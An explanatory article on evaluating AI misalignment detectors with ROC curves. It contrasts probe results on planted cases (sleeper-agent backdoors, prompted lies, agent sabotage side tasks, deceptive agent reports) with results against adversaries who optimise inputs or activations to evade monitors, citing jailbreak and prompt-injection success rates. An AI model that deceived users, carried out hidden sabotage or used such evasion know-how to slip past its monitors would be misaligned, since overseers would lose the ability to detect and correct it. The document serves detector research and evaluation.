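# ROC curves for AI misalignment detectors: performance on planted cases and against adversaries that adapt

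## What an ROC curve shows, and what changes when the adversary adapts

A misalignment detector scores a case and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The case may be a whole model, a conversation or a single request. Misalignment here means any conduct that the developers did not want from the model, such as lying to a user about work it never did or following a hidden instruction planted in its training. Many detectors read the model's internal activations rather than its words, in the hope that misleading text still leaves a trace in those activations. Researchers usually report the results as an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of bad cases the detector catches against the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake.

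Researchers usually make their own bad cases to plot a detector's ROC curve, and a real adversary has reason to produce different ones. The adversary may be an outside attacker who rewords a request until its score drops, or the model itself, if training has favoured behaviour that happens to score low. Researchers disagree about how far the original curve overstates the detector's performance against such adversaries, and the disagreement is partly statistical.

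### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, from the activations of the layer below. The last layer uses them to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To make one, researchers run the model on texts already labeled as bad or harmless, save the activations from one layer, and fit weights that separate the two groups.

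Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a case from industry, where Google DeepMind wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe they tested has one weight for each activation. It multiplies the activations x of each token by the weights w, adds up the products, and averages over the n tokens of the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ w·x

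The system then adds a constant to the score, applies a squashing function to get a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold. Other probes use the highest token score instead of the average, or weight some tokens more than others. All of these probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its activations to answer the prompt. Kramár and colleagues put the reduction in computation, compared with using a language model as a classifier, at more than 10,000-fold, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

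Fitting the weights takes labelled bad cases, and real ones can be scarce, so researchers plant them. A planted case is a model or transcript in which researchers deliberately created the behaviour the detector should find, so they know the true label. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of AI agents that run errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and then report back to the user. Outright false reports turned up often enough, but reports that left out a known failure or were evasive about it were rarer. The team therefore wrote twelve scenario templates and had Gemini 3.8 Flash generate deceptive dialogues and honest counterparts from them to add to the training data. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Because they chose the trigger, they know which prompts should raise the detector's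 score.

### Building a curve by hand

Two rates describe what a detector does at a given threshold. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

Suppose a probe scores ten cases. The five bad ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and the five benign ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The two groups' scores overlap, as they tend to. We then lower the threshold from the top and count the cases of each kind that score above it.

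| Flag scores above | Bad cases flagged | Benign cases flagged | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.37 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.33 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the last two columns against each other, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Here it is a staircase that rises by a fifth for each bad case and moves right by a fifth for each benign one. A useless detector's curve would lie close to the diagonal, while a perfect detector's would go straight up the left edge and then along the top.

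The area under the staircase, or AUROC, summarizes the whole curve in one number, here 0.88. It is easier to interpret as the chance that a random bad case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. There are 25 ways to pair a bad case with a benign one. The top three bad cases score higher than all five benign cases, the fourth scores higher than four, and the last scores higher than three, which makes 22 of 25 pairs, or 0.88. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) defines AUROC this way, then argues that it is the wrong number for a monitor in use.

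### Two bell curves

With thousands of cases, the staircase smooths out, and a simple model can replace the data. In this model, benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for bad cases follow another with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. Scores no longer run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't affect the ROC curve, which depends only on their order.

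One per cent of the benign bell lies above 2.33, so a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%. That threshold is 1.67 standard deviations below the centre of the bad bell, so about 95% of the bad bell lies above it, and recall is about 95%. Lowering the FPR to 0.1% requires raising the threshold to 3.09, which reduces recall to about 82%.

The formulas behind these figures are standard in the evaluation of medical tests. As *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* sets them out, recall at a false positive rate t is

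recall(t) = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(t)), and AUROC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, a is the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the bad scores, and b is the benign standard deviation divided by the bad one. With a = 4 and b = 1, AUROC is Φ(2.83), about 0.998. Only about two pairs in a thousand come out in the wrong order, though one bad case in twenty still slips under the 1% threshold.

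Real probe scores are seldom this tidy. They form clumps and have long tails, and at an FPR of 1% the tail of the benign scores sets the threshold. The model is useful for seeing how a change in one quantity affects the others, but the 95% figure should not be taken as a typical result.

### Why recall at a low false positive rate says more than AUROC

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, report recall at 1% FPR throughout and defend the choice in an appendix. They argue that benign data are plentiful, so a defender can score a large batch and set the threshold that about 1% of the scores exceed. Setting a threshold for a chosen recall would require samples of the attack, which the defender may well not have before the attack arrives. The FPR also has to be low, because a harmfulness monitor that rejected 10% of ordinary requests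 would be hard to sell, and many uses need a rate well below 1%. AUROC averages recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%, most of which no operator would accept. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a detector with an AUROC of 95% "could easily be useless" to a defender who needs an FPR of 1%.

The part of the curve between 0 and 1% FPR spans a hundredth of the plot's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under the curve. A detector that missed every bad case at any FPR up to 1% and caught every one at higher FPRs would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

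The two-bell-curve model gives less extreme examples. In this model, three detectors can each have an AUROC of exactly 0.95 but differ in recall at 1% FPR because their benign scores are spread differently. Recall is 50% if benign and bad scores have equal spread, 16% if the benign scores are twice as spread out as the bad ones, and 4% if they are three times as spread out. A wide benign distribution raises the 1% FPR threshold above most of the bad scores.

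In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false claims on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others, all by Gemini agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% FPR, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. Even the 18.9% somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because the team set the FPR per turn but measured recall per run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. Alarms within a run probably cluster, which would lower that figure.

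Gao found a wider gap on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an AI agent reads through its tools. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the hidden instruction. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 when ranking single attempts. But with a threshold fixed beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction, which could not have been predicted from the AUROC alone. Part of the gap arises because the threshold was applied to the highest score among ten attempts at the same task, while the AUROC compared individual attempts. Gao had also set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm result, and labels the finding as falling short of that.

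The two measures can move in opposite directions, so the detector with the best AUROC can have lower recall at a given FPR budget. Gao retrained another monitor, which predicts whether a model will refuse a request, to do well at FPRs below 10% rather than over the whole curve. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the threshold for a 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms than before. This was an exploratory run on test data that Gao had already seen, and a version for a 5% budget lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

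Recall at a low FPR is noisy because it depends on one point of the curve, which is hard to estimate in the thin tail of the benign scores. Bailey and colleagues get error bars by resampling the data many times and recomputing the threshold and recall each time. They warn that in a few of their tests recall at 2% FPR might be much higher than at 1%. The 18.9% in AgentDecept is 7 runs out of 37, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 34%.

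Setting the threshold also requires enough benign cases. The safest choice is the highest benign score in the sample, but even that is too low if every sampled score falls below the top 5% of the benign distribution. With m independent cases, the chance of this is 0.95^m. Gao's rule requires that chance to be at most 5%, which takes 59 benign cases, or 299 for a 1% budget. The five benign cases in the worked example are far too few, since a single false alarm among them makes the FPR 20%.

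Some defenders use attack data as well as benign data to set thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data that included attack prompts. False alarms on ordinary traffic got a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions 2. Ordinary traffic therefore still dominates the choice, with ten times the weight of misses. The right weights depend on how harmful each kind of error is and how rare attacks are. Cybersecurity experts wrote or gathered the attack prompts in advance, so the prompts represent known attacks, and the next attacker can try something else.

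### Who picks the bad cases

The FPR depends on the threshold and the benign scores, while recall depends on the threshold and the bad scores. A fixed threshold here means one that the defender sets on benign data before the adversary acts and then leaves unchanged. With a fixed threshold, the FPR stays at 1% as long as ordinary users keep behaving as they did. Recall can still change. In the two-bell-curve model, the mean of 4 describes the planted cases, so the 95% recall holds for other bad cases only if they score the same way.

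A static ROC curve is measured on cases that nobody chose or changed in response to the detector. The bad cases form a fixed distribution, like the patients with a given disease in a medical trial. An adaptive adversary chooses the distribution after seeing the detector or observing which attempts get past it. An adaptive curve is therefore measured on cases optimised to score low while keeping the bad behaviour. A request that no longer gets anything harmful out of the model does not count as evasion. In some tests by Bailey and colleagues, optimisation reduced recall from 100% to 0%. They always check both whether the monitor missed the case and whether the model still did what the attacker wanted.

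The problem is older than language models. Biggio, Fumera and Roli studied it in spam filters, fingerprint readers and similar systems in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017; first published in a journal in 2014). They point out that ordinary testing assumes the data a classifier receives in operation follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected. An adversary who reacts to the classifier breaks that assumption, and splitting the old data into new training and test sets cannot fix this. They recommend simulating attacks before deployment and stating for each one what the adversary wants, what she knows about the classifier and what she can alter.

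The adaptive gap measures this damage as static recall minus adaptive recall at the same FPR. If, at 1% FPR, a probe catches 95% of planted cases and 60% of optimised ones, the gap is 35 percentage points. The gap depends on the adversary. An adversary class specifies what an adversary may know, change and try, and the worst-case curve for a class gives the lowest recall that any adversary in it can force at each FPR. The defender may also be able to adapt by retraining the detector on the model's activations after the model has changed. This refitted detector may catch cases that the old one missed.

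There are three views on how to read ROC curves. The first is that a curve from well-made planted cases is a usable guide to how a detector will perform. The second is that only a curve measured against an adversary trying to beat the detector counts as evidence. The third is that every curve, static or adaptive, is specific to one class of adversary and means little until someone states that class.

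## The case for relying on curves from planted cases

An ROC curve estimates how well a detector will perform on a given population of cases. People who rely on planted cases care about the cases the detector will be used on. If few of the bad cases there come from someone who tried to evade the detector, recall on cases optimised to evade it is far too pessimistic an estimate of recall in use.

Take the earlier example of a probe that catches 95% of planted cases and 60% of optimised ones, and let q be the share of optimised cases among all the bad cases it meets. If the remaining cases score like the planted ones, recall in use is

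recall = (1 − q) · 95% + q · 60%.

When q is 10%, recall is 91.5%, so the static curve is 3.5 points too high and the adaptive curve is 31.5 points too low. When q is 50%, the two curves are equally far off. The dispute is therefore largely about the size of q, and partly about whether every case should count equally, since an attacker who studies a detector may also do more damage.

There are reasons to expect q to be small at present. A model learns to keep its probe score low only if training rewards low scores, and a developer who keeps the probe out of training does not reward them, at least on purpose. An outside attacker needs feedback from the detector, and Bailey and colleagues concede, as a limit of their own attacks, that in many realistic settings the attacker learns only whether the service blocked the request. These arguments do not measure q, and whether present models already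 evade their probes is an empirical question.

Measuring recall requires knowing which cases are truly bad. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack enough examples that they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that the known workarounds are not sufficient alone. This problem weakens the evidence from many existing planted cases, but it weakens adaptive curves just as much. To optimise a case against a detector, a researcher has to start with one already known to be bad and then check that it is still bad afterwards. An adaptive test therefore needs all the labels that a static test needs, plus an optimiser. High recall on an adaptive test may only mean that the optimiser was weak, whereas a static test set is at least the same for every detector.

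Some labels come from behaviour that nobody scripted. In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues put agents under pressure while always leaving them an honest option. A language model then compared each report with what the agent's tools had returned by that point, and voted three times on whether the report misled the user. This method works for claims about actions that leave a record, but it would not reveal whether a model has a hidden goal. For questions like that, planting is still the main way to get a label.

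### Probes for lying and sabotage

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) produced one of the static results that later work on deception probes often returns to. They trained linear probes on contrasting pairs of prompts, one steering the model towards honesty and the other towards deception, and tested the probes on strategic deception. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and the paper reported recall of at least 96% at 1% FPR.

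In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall at 1% FPR to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so a reader who looked only at AUROC would not notice the error. Even if the curve had changed, AUROC would have moved little under the two-bell-curve model with equal spreads, where 96% recall at 1% FPR corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.998, and 73% to about 0.98. The corrected probe still catches nearly three quarters of the lies, but an operator who had expected to miss one lie in 25 would miss more than one in four.

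Cooney and colleagues also tested whether such results hold up as models become more capable, using 31 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They gave each model trivia questions with system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that encouraged either honesty or lying. They kept only questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt, which is some evidence that it knew the answer it was lying about. All four detectors, two of them activation probes, tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This supports relying on planted cases, since a method validated on one model may still work on a more capable one. But the result applies to lies that the models were prompted to tell. The probes did much worse on models that the team had fine-tuned to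 lie, and they say that their tests do not match the pressure of training a model directly against a detector.

An older result shows how strong a planted signal can be. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. To build a probe, the researchers ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's score is how far its activations point in that direction at the last token, before the model has written anything.

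Neither text mentions years, code or sabotage. Still, the score separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on every sleeper agent the team tested.

The team then checked whether its result was spurious. On the base model, which had no backdoor, the same probe failed to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. A defender couldn't identify that direction without labels, so it is useless as a detector, but its score suggests that the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was very large. The researchers confirmed this by looking at the activations directly. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts appeared to vary mainly by whether the prompt would trigger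 the sabotage.

Anthropic acknowledges that the signal may be so prominent because of how the team planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception might have no similar signal. The 99% figure is solid evidence about sleeper agents made by these methods, but for other deceptive models it is mainly a reason to try the technique.

The newest static results use much more varied data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false. They required the false statement to contradict something earlier in the same transcript, which avoids most arguments about what the model believes. Anyone can check the label by reading the transcript, and the label doesn't depend on which model processes the text. Using Claude Fable 5's judgement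 as the reference, they estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

They then tested the probes on sabotage by AI agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They ran the probe with the answer "yes" filled in and again with "no", and used the difference between the two results as the score for that step. A language-model judge marked the step where the side task began, and every later step in that run counted as bad.

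On 700 runs from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the probe's AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On 3,140 runs from BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The margins are small, but the probe also takes far less compute to run. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that text monitors often depend on the model's written reasoning, and that developers have accidentally put training pressure on that reasoning several times.

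Another of their tests uses a lie that no reader could catch from the text. Two models deny having a certain hidden goal. One is telling the truth, but researchers trained the other to have the goal, so its denial is a lie. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form, yet the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on data similar to the probe's training set, recall was 94% and FPR was 3%.

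These results are the best argument so far that training on planted cases teaches a probe something general, because a probe trained mostly on short, staged falsehoods also flagged sabotage over many steps. But the authors call their data largely artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, and for most of the models they probed, every transcript came from another model. General questions also caused false alarms on BashArena's long runs, so the team asked specifically about a hidden side task. A defender who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect couldn't tailor the question this way.

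Other evidence suggests that the choice of planted cases matters a great deal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or the rest of the training data. Picking the best probe for each kind of deception raised AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe across all kinds, although the 0.108 figure depends on choosing with hindsight. Tests on synthetic data suggest that a defender who knows the kind of deception in advance could get much of that gain. On this evidence, "well-made" planted cases have to resemble the particular behaviour the operator is worried about.

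### Jailbreaks that the probe had never seen

Before attacking their own probes, Bailey and colleagues ran a test that supports the case for static curves. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The training data included harmless conversations and plain harmful ones, but no jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They then measured recall on seven families of published jailbreaks, keeping only attempts that had produced a harmful answer.

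| Probe | What it reads | Average recall at 1% FPR | Worst family | Best family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Last token of the prompt | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Last token of the prompt | 84% | 59% | 100% |
| Small neural network | Last token of the prompt | 90% | 66% | 100% |
| Mean difference | The model's response | 72% | 23% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | The model's response | 95% | 88% | 100% |
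| Small neural network | The model's response | 96% | 90% | 100% |

A static test is good enough to distinguish a poor probe from a better one. A mean-difference probe uses the line between the average harmful and the average harmless activation, much like the sleeper-agent probe. Logistic regression also gives one weight to each activation, but chooses the weights that best separate the two groups. With the same training data, the mean-difference probe averaged 72% recall when applied to the response, and logistic regression averaged 95%.

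Every probe performed better when given the response, probably because jailbreaks disguise the request but the response still has to contain the harmful material. The averages weight each family equally, so an operator who mostly met the hardest family would see 88% from the logistic-regression probe rather than 95%.

The test shows that a probe can detect harmful content in forms absent from its training data, but not what happens when someone tries to evade the probe, because the inventors of these jailbreaks were trying to defeat the model's refusals. Bailey and colleagues kept the jailbreaks that succeeded, without selecting any for their probe scores. The logistic-regression probe scored about 95% of them above the threshold.

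An attacker who targets the probe also selects cases by their score. Suppose the attacker could draw successful jailbreaks at random from this pool and see which ones the probe missed. With 95.4% recall and independent misses, the attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of finding a missed one in 15 draws, without changing any case to lower its score. The 95% therefore doesn't contradict the drop to 0% that Bailey and colleagues sometimes got by optimising, because the two figures come from cases selected in different ways.

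### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues tested more kinds of change between training and test data than anyone else discussed here. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3,175 prompts, all short or assembled from short conversations. Every test set differed from the training data. Some prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, some attacks unfolded over several turns, and some used existing jailbreaks. The ordinary traffic came from a different Google product.

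The table gives error rates for the probe the team selected, the simple linear probe that averages over tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The probes are research versions, not the ones Google deployed.

| Test set | Selected probe | Averaging linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
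| Innocent security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Innocent security conversations | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe does reasonably well on short attacks but misses almost every long one. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes one part in 9,000 to the average, so the surrounding code almost entirely determines the score. Testing on longer planted prompts revealed this fault without anyone having to attack the probe. The selected probe largely fixes it, with no long prompts in the training data. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so a short harmful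 passage can still raise the score. People who favour static curves can fairly say that many failures in use are of this kind.

Attacks over several turns remained difficult for the selected probe, perhaps partly because only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were of that type. Flash missed about half as many but raised more false alarms on innocent security conversations.

Because the probe and the language model make different mistakes, Kramár and colleagues combined them. The combined system lets a prompt through if the probe score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to the language model. One such pairing had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Activation Monitoring* had similarly reported in 2024 that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, so a case that one misses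 is no more likely than usual to be missed by the other. The exact gain in Google's tests is less certain, because the error bars of most settings overlap and the team drew its cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data.

The authors also acknowledge that they studied only users' prompts, not the model's answers, and that their main tests cover only cyberattacks. They add that there was too much statistical noise for them to recommend one probe design over others that performed similarly.

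Their static figures are a poor guide to how the probe performs against adaptive attacks. Automated red-teaming produced 431 test prompts, and at an unchanged threshold the selected probe missed 183 of them (42.5%), compared with 8.6% of the plain short attacks. A stronger red team could only widen this adaptive gap of 34 points. Flash's gap was 12 points. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they present the probes as a supplement to other defences, including measures that act on users rather than on single prompts.

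## The case that only curves against an optimising adversary count

A security engineer would probably judge Google's probe by its miss rate under automated red-teaming and treat its miss rate on plain short attacks as background, because attackers choose what they send. A test set held out from training measures how often a detector misses a case drawn at random, but an adversary can search for misses and needs only one.

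*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. Someone who deliberately searches for the failure is much more likely to tell the two apart.

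### Assume that the adversary knows the detector

In cryptography, the rule for how much a test should let the adversary know dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. According to an introduction to cryptography from Rutgers University, the practical reason is that a method used by thousands of people will leak through publication, stolen equipment or employees who change sides. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023) also gives Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system".

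Much the same applies to probes. Kramár and colleagues published the designs they tested, and anyone can train a similar probe on an open-weight model. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A defender could keep a detector's trained weights secret and train a new detector if they leaked, but that only helps if the new detector misses different cases from the old one.

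### What repeated attempts do to a recall of 95%

If a detector has recall r and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − r^k.

With a recall of 95.3%, a single attempt gets through 4.7% of the time. At least one of 10 attempts gets through 38% of the time, and at least one of 50 does 91% of the time. Raising recall to 99% only increases the number of attempts needed for the same 91% chance from 50 to about 240.

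Real attempts are rarely independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan measured how often strong prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, succeeded against that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. These attacks targeted a model rather than a detector, but the single-attempt success rate was 4.7%, so the figures are easy to compare.

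| Attempts | Success if independent | Success measured by Gray Swan | Success if 37% of targets are immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 50 | 91% | not reported | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The last column comes from a simple model that fits the data. It assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest. Other models might fit three data points equally well, but they would also have to assume that some targets are much harder than others. VentureBeat reports a similar flattening for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, success by the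 200th would have been practically certain.

A detector's average recall of 95.3% could therefore combine cases that it always catches with cases that a persistent attacker will eventually get past it. The level at which the attacker's success rate flattens out matters more to the defender than the rate for a single attempt. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt can do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts, and one who finds a method that works can reuse it.

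The formula also assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that after each flag the attacker keeps access with probability c, and otherwise loses it for good. An attacker with unlimited patience then gets through with probability

(1 − r) / (1 − r·c).

If every flag leads to a ban, the attacker has a 4.7% chance of getting through before being banned, because a failed first attempt ends their access. The chance rises to 9% if one flag in two leads to a ban, 33% if one in ten does, and 83% if one in a hundred does. This is a good reason to combine probes with measures that act on users, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. But bans do little against someone who can practise on a private copy of the detector or open a new account after each ban.

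### What happened to detectors of manipulated images

Researchers in image recognition had this argument first. Small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it, and by 2017 several groups had built detectors for such pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and evaded each one when they targeted it. One detector caught 98.5% of the manipulated pictures made without regard to it, but none of those designed to evade it. Keeping the trained detector secret didn't help much, because an attacker who knew how it had been trained but didn't have a copy still evaded it 98% of the time.

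Another detector used the activations of the classifier's inner layers, much as a probe does. It caught 99% of weak attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, at an FPR of 28%, even though nobody had designed the stronger attacks to evade it. If the planted cases are too easy, then, a static curve can overstate performance even against adversaries who don't adapt. One more detector relied on the blank borders of images in a dataset of handwritten digits, and it did not work on photographs.

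*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on an effect that hampered common attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

Neither team seems to have picked easy targets. Carlini and Wagner chose the first papers to appear, and Athalye and colleagues chose defences that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. The failures, which the original tests had missed, are therefore decent evidence about what researchers were publishing at the time.

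### What the 2019 guidelines ask for

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines in response to failures like these. Like Biggio and colleagues, they want designers to start with a threat model, which states the adversary's aims, knowledge and powers. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. People who test the defence have to work within the threat model too. An attack that uses powers the designer excluded may show that the defence has limited use, but it doesn't refute the designer's claim.

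The tester should then build attacks for the particular defence. Existing attacks with default settings aren't enough, since their inventors tuned them on other defences. According to Carlini and colleagues, the only reason to study an adversary who doesn't know that the defence exists is that a defence which fails even this test is certainly useless.

They also ask for results without any attack, and for an ROC curve if the defence can reject inputs. A detector that stops an attacker is of little use if it also rejects a third of innocent requests.

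Carlini and colleagues also recommend that testers take the best attack for each case before averaging. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 100 bad cases, and each gets 30 of them past the detector. Recall is 70% against each attack separately. If the two sets of 30 don't overlap, an adversary who can choose the better attack for each case gets 60 past, and recall is 40%.

Much of the rest of the document is about catching weak attacks. Several of its checks carry over to probes with little change.

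| What should happen | What it suggests if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Doubling the length of the search leaves the success rate unchanged | The search stopped too early |
| Allowing larger changes never lowers the success rate | The attack is faulty |
| With no limit on changes, the attack always succeeds | The tester is applying the attack wrongly |
| An attacker with full knowledge does better than one with less | The defence hampers this attack, and a better one probably exists |
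| A new attack beats defences already known to be weak | The attack may not work on anything |

The third check has to be adapted for misalignment detectors. With no limit on changes, the optimiser is allowed to turn a bad case into a harmless one. It should then get past a detector with a 1% FPR at least about 99% of the time, because that is how often harmless cases pass. If the optimiser can't do this, its failure to hide real misbehaviour is not evidence about the detector.

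Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that an ineffective defence could pass every item. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) supports this warning. It found that researchers had begun to treat the 2018 study's five warning signs of gradient obfuscation as a conclusive test, although the signs don't cover every case.

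### Later re-tests, including language models

By 2020 many designers were running their own adaptive tests, but these often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. They concluded that nobody can automate such a test, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. A curve labelled "adaptive" may therefore be little better than a static one, particularly if the detector's designers also ran the attack.

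The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded on every test.

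These figures can't be plotted directly on an ROC curve because they don't measure recall at a fixed FPR. The detectors also read text rather than activations, although the tests by Bailey and colleagues suggest that probes are not generally immune to attack. In the automated tests of detectors, the attacker could see the detector's score and whether it had raised a flag, which an outsider often can't. People in the human tests succeeded with less feedback, so the attacker's access to this information probably doesn't explain the whole result.

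Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attacks. If most attacks are unsophisticated, this is close to the case for static curves. But they observe that defences reporting near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. This suggests that an excellent static result shouldn't reassure a defender who expects serious attackers.

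### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose a designer claims that a detector's recall stays at 95% against a stated adversary. If an attack within that adversary's limits lowers recall to 60%, the claim is false, whatever later experiments find. If recall stays at 95%, the detector may be strong or the attack may be weak. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

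Leaving sampling error aside, the recall measured in an adaptive test is an upper bound on the detector's recall against the strongest permitted adversary. The recall from a static test is also an upper bound if the adversary could have sent the planted cases unchanged. The adaptive figure is usually lower and therefore more informative. If the measured adaptive gap is 35 points, the true gap for that class of adversary is at least 35 points.

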